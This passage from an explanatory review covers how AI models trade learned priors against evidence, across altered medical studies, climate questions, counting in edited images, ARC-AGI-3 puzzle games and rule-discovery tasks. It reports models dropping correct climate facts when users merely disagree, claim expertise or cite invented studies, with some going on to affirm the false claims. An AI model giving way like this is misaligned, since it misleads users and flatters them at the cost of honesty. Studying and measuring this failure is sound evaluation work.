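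It is also unclear what the user wanted to know. Many of the original questions begin "Given these studies", so a model that answers "higher" may be correctly reporting the studies' findings. The same ambiguity makes ClashEval hard to score. With the sceptical prompt, the user asks directly about plausibility, which removes much of the ambiguity, and the models still barely changed their answers. Those results therefore seem to deserve more weight than the results with the standard prompt.

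It is harder to judge how dangerous the answers are. The correct answer to 46 percent of the original questions was "no difference", so a model that followed the altered evidence often concluded that the poison had no effect, which is false but unlikely to persuade anyone to use it. None of the four answer options lets a model say that the study looks corrupted. The closest is "uncertain", but the prompt defines it in terms of imprecise or missing evidence.

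Mo and colleagues decline to say where faithfulness to a document should end, and a single rule would probably be a mistake. Someone checking a database for errors needs to know exactly what the record contains, and a model that silently corrected it would hide the error. A patient asking about a treatment needs to be warned if it is dangerous. A reply can serve both people by reporting the finding and adding that the treatment is a known poison. The main thing missing from the tested models' replies was that warning.

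In ClashEval, models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth, but here they accepted evidence on a bowling ball about as readily as evidence on a plausible drug. A likely reason is that ClashEval's models had an answer of their own to give instead, such as the usual dose. Models have no remembered figure for how bowling balls affect blood pressure, so a model that rejected the evidence could only respond that something is wrong.

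### When the text does not state the answer

The documents in both medical tests more or less stated the conclusion, but in clinical cases the model usually has to infer it. For example, the textbook response to a young woman with pain low in her abdomen includes a pregnancy test. If her notes mention that surgeons removed her uterus two years ago, the test is almost certainly pointless, but that conclusion isn't written in the notes. A model that fails to connect the operation with the decision will give the textbook answer. The danger here, as with the five-legged dog, is relying too much on the prior.

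In a 2025 study that Windisch cites, Bedi and colleagues altered the usual structure of the answers in medical test questions and found that models' performance could change. That fits the idea that part of a high score comes from recognising familiar questions. It is weaker evidence of inflexible clinical reasoning, because an unusual set of options can confuse a reader who has understood the case. A cleaner test would use two altered versions of each case, one with a decisive detail changed and the other with an equally noticeable but irrelevant detail changed. If a model's accuracy fell only in the first version, the unfamiliar wording could not be the cause.

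On climate questions, models are also better at recalling facts than at using evidence. *Can We Trust AI on Climate Information?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, tested up to 33 models. According to *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly. The top scores fell to between 71 and 77 percent when models had to judge whether given evidence supported a claim or counted against it. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, models averaged 33.8 percent, about what guessing among three options would give.

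Those scores are overall percentages, so they can't show whether priors caused the errors. A model might ignore the evidence and answer "supports" whenever it believes the claim. Its errors would then occur mainly where a true claim comes with poor evidence or a false claim comes with good evidence, whereas a model that misread the evidence would make errors in all kinds of cases. Scoring the mismatched cases separately would distinguish the two faults.

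### Disagreement, credentials and invented evidence

The most widely reported part of the UNESCO study concerns the opposite error. Researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with a claim to expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. All 15 models abandoned some of these answers. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

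Only the third kind of pressure looks much like evidence. Bare disagreement, such as "are you sure?", has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An objection from someone who knows the subject is somewhat stronger evidence, but hardly so on whether carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change. Some models abandoned that fact.

A claim to expertise should add weight to an opinion that experts might hold. Here it should have had the opposite effect, because climate scientists almost never deny the role of carbon dioxide. A user who denies it while claiming to be a climate scientist gives the model a reason to doubt the credential.

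An invented study would be evidence if it were real, but a model that can't look it up has to allow for the chance that the user made it up. This limits how much the study should count. If one in 20 users arguing this point would cite an invented study when their claim is false, a citation can favour the claim by at most 20 to 1. That is enough to change a hesitant answer about an obscure measurement, but far too little to overturn an established fact with odds of many thousands to 1.

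According to Global Issues, roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, the weakest kind of pressure. That is a share of only the changed answers, though the report's lead author comes close to saying in an interview that models abandon eight in ten of their correct answers. If the 31 to 35 points cover all the answers that changed, bare disagreement accounted for about 25 to 28 of them.

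The results also don't show that disagreement is more persuasive than fake evidence, because disagreement came first. It changed all the answers that would have changed under any pressure, so the credentials and the invented studies were tested only on answers that had already survived at least one challenge. To compare the three, researchers would have to start a fresh conversation for each.

News accounts also differ on how far the models went. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model ended up confirming false statements, while Global Issues reports that only some did. This matters because a model that stops defending an answer has done less damage than one that argues for the false claim. The report also can't be used to compare products, because it names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no results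 for individual models, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*.

Illingworth ran his own small test in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure. No assistant changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five the user had said they were a climate scientist. Nine informal conversations per product are too few for a firm conclusion about any of them, but the results suggest that the kind of pressure matters, and that a large average drop across 15 mostly unnamed models may not apply to the assistant a particular person is using.

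### Repetition and second chances

Researchers at the University of Arizona studied how seven models responded in longer conversations, with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The university's news release, *Study* (2026), says that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least.

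All seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics, and the tests with false documents found something similar for obscure people and films. Part of this is reasonable, since a model that knows little about a subject should hold its opinion less firmly. But a user who repeats a false statement adds hardly any evidence, so even a weak prior should not move far. Some models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. A fixed prior of any strength can't explain that pattern if the user's messages contain nothing new.

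DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable model, but largely because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret the sarcasm, so the result reflects the scoring as much as the model.

Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. But a model that changes any answer when questioned would also correct all its errors on true-or-false questions, so this result alone doesn't show that the models checked their work. The UNESCO test has the opposite limitation, because it challenged only correct answers, and a model that never changed its answers would have passed.

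The effect of asking a model to reconsider depends on both how many errors it fixes and how many correct answers it abandons. Suppose a model fixes all its errors when asked but also abandons a third of its correct answers. If it was right 90 percent of the time, it gains 10 points and loses 30, and its accuracy falls to 70 percent. If it was right only 60 percent of the time, it gains 40 points and loses 20, and its accuracy rises to 80 percent. So asking a model to check its answer is most likely to reduce accuracy on the questions it already handles well.

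## Experiments with altered images

A fifth leg on a dog in an altered picture is a detail anyone can check, unlike a line buried in a patient's notes. The main question in these tests is whether a model that says the dog has four legs missed the extra one or detected it and followed its prior anyway.

### From picture to answer

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text, and a common type has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers describing its contents. A projection layer converts those lists into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then takes the converted patches and the question as input and generates an answer.

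A model can miss an extra leg added to a picture of a four-legged animal because of an error at any stage of processing. The image encoder may represent the patches too coarsely to separate two overlapping legs, or the language model may receive a good representation and not use it. An unaltered photograph reveals neither fault, because "four" is correct whether or not the model used the image to count the legs.

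### Ninety-one animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, for a list of 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each animal from the side and then added a leg, with four attempts at each edit. For each animal, the researchers kept one picture in which the extra leg was clear, if there was one. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They produced each of the 91 pictures at three resolutions, making 273 images. They tested models with two prompts that didn't name the animal. One was "How many legs does this animal have?" and the other was an instruction to count the legs.

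Six other sets followed the same idea. They included Adidas logos with a fourth stripe, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. Another set was half famous optical illusions and half versions redrawn so that the well-known answer was wrong. The last set contained grids in which one cell broke the pattern around it.

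The table gives average results for five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both percentages are shares of all answers. For the grids, the "usual" answer is the one the surrounding cells suggest.

| Kind of picture | Images | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 207 | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 120 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
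| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | 84 | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Average of the seven | | 17.1 | 75.7 |

For the animal images, about 96 percent of the wrong answers gave the usual leg count. The paper reports this as 94 percent, but its table shows that 94 percent is the share of all answers.

The same models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. That shows they had learned what the subjects normally look like, but a model that ignored the legs would also have scored 100 percent.

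The score on illusions is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Four of the five models did well on the originals and badly on the redrawn versions, as expected if they were recalling the famous answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on the originals (43 percent) than on the redrawn versions (66 percent), so recall can't fully explain its errors.

### Asking the model to look again

Asking the models to double-check in a follow-up message raised their average accuracy from 17.1 to 19.8 percent. Telling them beforehand to answer only from what was visible raised it from 17.1 to 18.9 percent. On the animal images, telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1 to 2.8 percent.

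A much stronger hint had a larger effect. Vo and colleagues showed two models a four-legged and a five-legged animal, both correctly labelled, and warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 percent. The share of o4-mini's answers giving the usual count fell from 97 to 13 percent, but only 8.3 percent of its answers were right.

Nearly four in five of o4-mini's answers were now wrong numbers other than the usual count, which suggests that it had not perceived the legs accurately to begin with. GPT-4.1's improvement may not reflect good perception either, because a model that copied "five" from the example every time would have scored about 75 percent.

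o4-mini used cropping and zooming tools on about 40 percent of the animal questions but still answered only 8.3 percent of those correctly. Across all seven sets, its accuracy was 52 percent when it used the tools, though the model itself determined when to use them, so those pictures may have been easier.

### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that mostly uses small numbers, which should be easy to count. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. For each pair, an image generator drew an ordinary version and then changed the number of one part, producing images such as a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. The researchers checked every pair by hand and marked where the counted parts were. In the main test, each question offered four numbers, including the true count and the usual one.

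Sixteen models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the usual count 39.1 percent of the time and another wrong number 11.4 percent of the time, so the usual count made up 77 percent of their errors. If the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, that share would have been about a third. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the share was still about 74 percent.

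People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, but those scores use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so individual mistakes are not counted. In Vo's study, volunteers answered individually, and those who saw an altered animal for two seconds were right 94 percent of the time. When shown the animal for a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and gave the usual count in about a third of their answers.

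Errors can cluster on one number even if a model is merely bad at counting, as the hurried volunteers show, though Alzahrani and colleagues argue that such errors would be spread across different numbers. Suppose a model sees a picture so poorly that its impression is only three times as probable if the dog has five legs as if it has four. If one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, the odds still favour four by 333 to 1, so the model should answer "four". A model with poor vision and perfect reasoning would therefore make the same clustered errors as one with good vision and an excessive prior.

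Another finding from the study fits this account. Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 percent of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. A missing leg could be hidden behind another leg, but an extra leg in plain view is harder to reconcile with the usual count.

### Do models simply count badly?

Models do have trouble counting objects in images to some extent. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on pictures with no usual count. Depending on the set-up, the model gave the exact number for 58 to 80 percent of dot arrays, but for only 21 to 25 percent of photographs crowded with similar objects. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 percent when the true count was two to 20 percent when it was seven or more. When a model misreads a game screen, it is likewise unclear what it perceived.

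Several controls help separate poor counting from bias toward the usual answer. One replaces the familiar object with an unfamiliar one. When Vo and colleagues asked a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four rectangles from five, it was right 65.5 percent of the time. On four- and five-legged animals it was right 49.7 percent of the time, about what it would get by always answering "four", and it gave that answer for 99 percent of the five-legged ones. Familiarity therefore lowered accuracy, but the model was already poor at counting rectangles. The patterned grids also suggest that poor counting doesn't explain all the errors. Models learned no fixed number for those cells in training, yet 56 percent of their errors matched the surrounding pattern.

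In a second control, Vo and colleagues removed the background by cutting the subjects out of their surroundings or redrawing flags and boards without the familiar context. Average accuracy rose from 17.1 to 38.1 percent, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 percent, so recognising the subject clearly contributed to the errors. But correct answers replaced only about half of the lost usual answers. Ordinary miscounts replaced the rest, rising from about 7 to 27 percent of all answers.

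Removing an object's name from the question tests whether the name triggers the usual answer. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" left accuracy almost unchanged, so recognising the bird in the picture was enough to trigger it. In Vo's study, however, adding a label such as "Adidas" to the picture lowered average accuracy to 12.6 percent. Naming the subject in the question lowered o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces from 44 to 16 percent. Accuracy on animals did not drop, but it was already close to zero.

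Models trained to point at objects show that at least some systems can detect the extra legs. Moondream, which has 2 billion parameters, returns a coordinate for each leg, and the researchers counted the coordinates. This gave the right number for 74 percent of the altered animals. The much larger Molmo-72B was right 49 percent of the time overall and 90 percent of the time when it pointed. Other models may have encoders that miss the extra legs.

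### Information that never reaches the answer

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using LLaVA-OneVision's internal activity. The probes were right 95 percent of the time on the encoder's output, 91 percent after the projection layer and 89 percent at the language model's last layer. The model's own answers, however, were no better than chance. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge.

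The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. On the rectangle images, a probe at the last layer was always right, while the model's answers were right only 65.5 percent of the time. The model had no memorised number of rectangles that could override the image, so it can fail to use information it has encoded even without a conflicting prior. An animal probe trained on 5,598 images may also have gained accuracy by learning to recognise traces of editing, because the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of it.

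Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. When the models answered correctly, the parts to be counted received 35 percent more attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 percent more in Gemma-3-4B than when they answered incorrectly. Increasing attention to those parts improved accuracy in all 14 models with downloadable weights, which is better evidence that attention affects accuracy than the correlation alone. But the method relies on regions that people had marked, so it also gives the model the location of the relevant parts.

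The gains from this and three other remedies were small:

| Remedy | Models | Gain in accuracy (points) | Fall in usual answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers tried 12 settings per model and kept the best.

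*Seeing What Is Actually There* tested crops and zoomed-in views, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. Without these aids, GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on the original pictures and 46.7 percent on the altered ones. The prompts stated the usual expectation before asking the question, so a plain question would probably produce the error less often than these scores suggest.

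### Newer models

The figures in Vo's table are well out of date. GPT-5, released later in 2025, averaged 30.7 percent on the same seven sets, with 85 percent on chess pieces but only 5 percent on animals. In 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance published much higher scores with its *Seed2.0* models: 42.8 percent for GPT-5.4, 66.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, 73.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6 for the April version of Seed2.0 Lite. ByteDance gives one overall score per model, so it's unclear whether scores on animals have improved as much as the rest.

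CounterCount reports less favourable results for recent models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9 percent on ordinary pictures, the highest of the 16 models, but 47.5 percent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, with 64.6 percent, followed by Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1 percent.

Part of the gap between the two tests may come from reasoning, which was off in CounterCount's main runs. But turning it on added only about 4 points in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried, so reasoning would have to help the proprietary models far more to explain the difference. Newer models may also have trained on Vo's pictures, which have been public since 2025, or on similar ones. Running the same proprietary models on newly made pictures, with reasoning on and off, would help separate the two explanations.

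## Tests in unfamiliar settings, where learned heuristics help or mislead

An altered picture contradicts one expectation in an otherwise familiar scene, but in an unfamiliar game, a model may not know what the objects are, what its controls do or what counts as winning. It can find out only by acting, so its learned expectations affect both what it tries next and how it interprets each result.

### Games without instructions

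ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Each game has at least six levels. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists what a player may rely on, which is that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and the developers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. They also compared new games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

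Some priors help in these games. A player who didn't expect objects to persist, for example, could hardly begin. But the guess "this is Tetris" is nearly always wrong because the designers intended it to be. Like the altered pictures, the games can't show how often this kind of prior helps in ordinary settings, such as with new software, most of which works much like older software.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline, and 100 percent means the model matched or beat that baseline on every level. A model that gets through a level by long trial and error earns little credit, so a score of 5 percent doesn't mean it solved 5 percent of the games. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 percent.

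### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines what went wrong in 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent on the benchmark, respectively. Both models repeatedly explained what they saw by naming a game they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout, and then used up actions on moves that would make sense in that game.

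In the game cd82, the player uses a bucket of paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. One control rotates the bucket and another dips it, and the player must turn the bucket the right way before dipping. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. Those theories also predict that some action will change the colour of some cells, so seeing the colours change does little to distinguish them from the true rule. Dipping, rotating and dipping again would be much more informative, but a player who believes the game is Flood-It has little reason to try it.

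Opus 4.7 failed on cd82 in a different way. By its fourth action it had identified a control that rotated the bucket, and by its sixth another that applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero. ARC Prize found this pattern, in which a model correctly identifies a local effect but not the rule behind it, more often than any other. Analogies with known games were a conspicuous but less common fault, though they could still lead to failure. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout and also scored zero.

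A misleading expectation can also come from the game itself. Opus cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won with this theory, so winning seemed to confirm it. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept using a version of its old theory until the run ended.

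The two models tended to make opposite mistakes. Opus often settled on a wrong theory early and acted on it confidently. In the terms of the coin experiments, it treated its first impression as if it were worth a great many observations. GPT-5.5 was more likely to name the right idea and then not use it, as if its own finding were worth almost none. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, it identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

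The analysis relies heavily on AI labelling. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand. It doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard tests, so the account of its thinking comes from separate runs in an "analysis mode" that produced fuller descriptions of the game. Asking a model to describe an unfamiliar screen may prompt it to make comparisons with familiar games, and a model that writes "this looks like Breakout" isn't necessarily choosing its moves on that basis. A cleaner test would be to tell the model beforehand that the game resembles no existing one and see whether its moves change.

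### What the set-up lets a model remember

Some of these failures may have been due less to priors than to memory. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past actions and some short notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

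A model in that position has to interpret the game afresh on every turn, and its first guess comes from its prior, so it could easily return to Tetris even after ruling it out ten moves earlier. That might explain some of GPT-5.5's drifting, although OpenAI tested the idea only on the later model.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between actions and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model also produced a sixth as much output. It solved all six levels of the game cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

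Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with software called Schema. It has the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against the record of the game so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 percent on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Still, the same weights had produced scores of about 13, 38 and 95 percent.

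Schema's advantage probably comes partly from how easily a program can be proven wrong. A program that predicts the colour of every cell after the next move is wrong if even one cell differs, while the theory "this is like Breakout" is vague enough to fit almost any result.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize foundation tested it in two set-ups. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

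Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from the game s5i5, in which the model noted the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts. These notes may have helped for the same reason that writing out the counts of coin tosses restored the tosses' weight as evidence.

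Later models have gone slightly higher. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, under the date 17 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this score, too, depended on the adapter. The table below gives each model's best score in each set-up, in percent:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
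| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

In April 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 paper still described highly efficient adaptation to new problems as well beyond what machines could do. The September results overturn that for games of this kind. They also show that the May analysis isn't evidence that language models in general can't stop relying on familiar games. The faults found in May may well persist in cheaper models, though. In ARC Prize's table, two models from October 2026 score 2.8 percent (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 5.8 percent (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

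Both set-ups use the same weights, so the gap can't come from what a model learned in training. It more likely comes from lost evidence. In the standard set-up, a model has to choose what to write down before it knows what matters, and it can't later use an observation it didn't record to rule out a wrong theory.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. In the standard set-up, they rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum, as expected if the model had to keep rebuilding its theory from incomplete notes. With the adapter, they stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 percent over the same range. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may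 come from a fuller record of the game.

Constantin also notes that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the two set-ups. When both models use the same set-up, the figures are 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize defends its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare companies' models, according to the news site The Decoder. The adapter scores seem more informative about whether priors override evidence, because they show what a model infers when the evidence is still available to it. The standard scores better reflect what may happen when a long task no longer fits in the context window and the model has only its own notes to rely on.

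Practice on similar games could have raised the scores in both set-ups. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the benchmark's private code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3's public games have been available since March 2026. Practising on thousands of similar games would give a model a prior that suits the test, though nobody has shown that Astra did this.

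Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomes the result but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects more trouble with open-ended tasks. That seems plausible, since these games respond immediately to every action and their rules never change within a level. A wrong theory about a company's sales or a patient's symptoms can go uncontradicted for months.

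### Tests that can only confirm

Even a model that remembers everything can fail to learn a rule if it runs the wrong tests. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told "yes". But the real rule, any three numbers in increasing order, also allows that triple, so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1 to 1, and more tests like it would add nothing. The triple 1, 2, 3 separates them because only the real rule allows it.

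A reasoner could therefore update perfectly after every answer and still never find the rule. Its prior would have determined which evidence it collected.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this experiment on eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they were tested with and without thinking mode. Each of the 80 games started with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, including the hidden one. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule.

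All eleven models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. For every 100 fitting triples, they proposed between 14 and 72 breaking ones. Their success rates at finding the rule ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tried to break their guesses more often also found the rule more often, though this link was weaker among the models that weren't thinking.

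With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent, even though its breaking tests fell from 50 to 14 per 100 fitting tests. Better reasoning about the answers can apparently make up, at least partly, for a one-sided choice of tests.

The measure is also imperfect because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it. One set of four rules in the study includes "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest". If a model guesses the first rule but the second is true, the triple 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which the psychologists Klayman and Ha raised against Wason's study in 1987, but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. A better measure would count the tests whose answer could have ruled out the current guess in favour of another rule that fits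 the earlier answers.

The researchers tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last triple and reverse it. "Dual-Goal" asks it to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't, so that a "no" becomes a discovery about the second rule. These are the average success rates in percent:

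| Models | Original prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five without thinking | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42 to 56 percent, matches the figures for the thinking models only. When Qwen3-32B ran without thinking, Dual-Goal cut its success rate from 33 to 10 percent. Keeping track of two rules may be too hard for a model that can't write out its reasoning.

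It's also unclear whether the prompts worked by changing the tests. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 50 to 59 percent, but its ratio of breaking to fitting tests barely changed. In Qwen3-8B with thinking, the same prompt made each turn about 58 percent longer, and the extra reasoning could account for some of the gain.

The habit carried over to other tasks. On a task that asks which objects switch on a machine, the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised the thinking models' average success rate from 52 to 62 percent but did not change the other models' rate. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to imitate the tests those models had proposed under the prompt. The models then did better on both tasks without it. When told that its answers to hard mathematics problems were wrong and given up to five more attempts, the 8-billion-parameter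 model eventually solved 60 percent of one set, compared with 33 percent before the training. The larger model's gain could have been due to chance.

None of the models in this study is recent, so their success rates are probably a poor guide to the current best ones. The remedy has since appeared in stronger systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open Qwen model that test each theory about a game with a short batch of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. Recording ruled-out hypotheses directly addresses a model's tendency to keep returning to its Tetris theory. The agents scored 75.56 on a public ARC-AGI-3 competition leaderboard, but Frieder credits many design choices together, so the files' share of that score is unknown.

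### Popularity, order and remembered numbers

Shortcuts can also conflict with a model's own knowledge. To decide which of two rivers is longer, a model could recall and compare their lengths, or it could pick the more famous river. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested which method ten open models use across ten kinds of comparison, including the heights of mountains, the populations of cities and the capacities of stadiums. The prompt contains no evidence about the answer, so both the facts and the shortcut come from training.

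The researchers also asked each model for the numbers separately. Comparing those numbers would have produced the right answer considerably more often than the models did. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, were barely better than chance at the comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse comparisons, because they often didn't use those numbers when comparing.

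Three cues affected the answers: how popular each item was, which one the question mentioned first, and how closely its name was associated with words such as "longest". To separate their effects, Lehmann and colleagues selected a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. On these questions, a right answer was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely when popularity pointed to it as when popularity pointed to the wrong answer. Word association had a slightly smaller effect.

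Order had the largest effect of the three in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. This tendency is hard to defend as a heuristic, because the researchers asked every question in both orders, so position carried no information.

Popularity is informative about city size because people write more about large cities than small ones, but the balanced questions deliberately remove that advantage. Suppose the more popular of two cities is the larger one 70 percent of the time, and the populations a model remembers rank the two correctly 90 percent of the time. The odds of being right are then about 2.3 to 1 for popularity and 9 to 1 for memory, so if the cues err independently, the model should follow its memory when they disagree. For obscure towns, memory might be right only 60 percent of the time,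 or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model should follow popularity instead.

The larger models showed signs of being selective in this way. They tended to rely on their remembered numbers when those numbers were far apart, close to the truth and stable across wordings of the question, and on the cues when the numbers were unreliable. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two remembered numbers made almost no difference. These are correlations, and popular items probably differ from obscure ones in ways the study didn't measure. Still, they suggest that some of the larger models' shortcuts are a reasonable response to poor knowledge.

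Letting Qwen3 models think before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't make them fully consistent with their own numbers. In some of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

### When a prior helps with little data

A model's expectations may be most useful when there is only a little evidence. The method in *AutoElicit*, cited earlier, uses a language model to propose prior distributions for the parameters of a small statistical model, then updates them with the limited data available.

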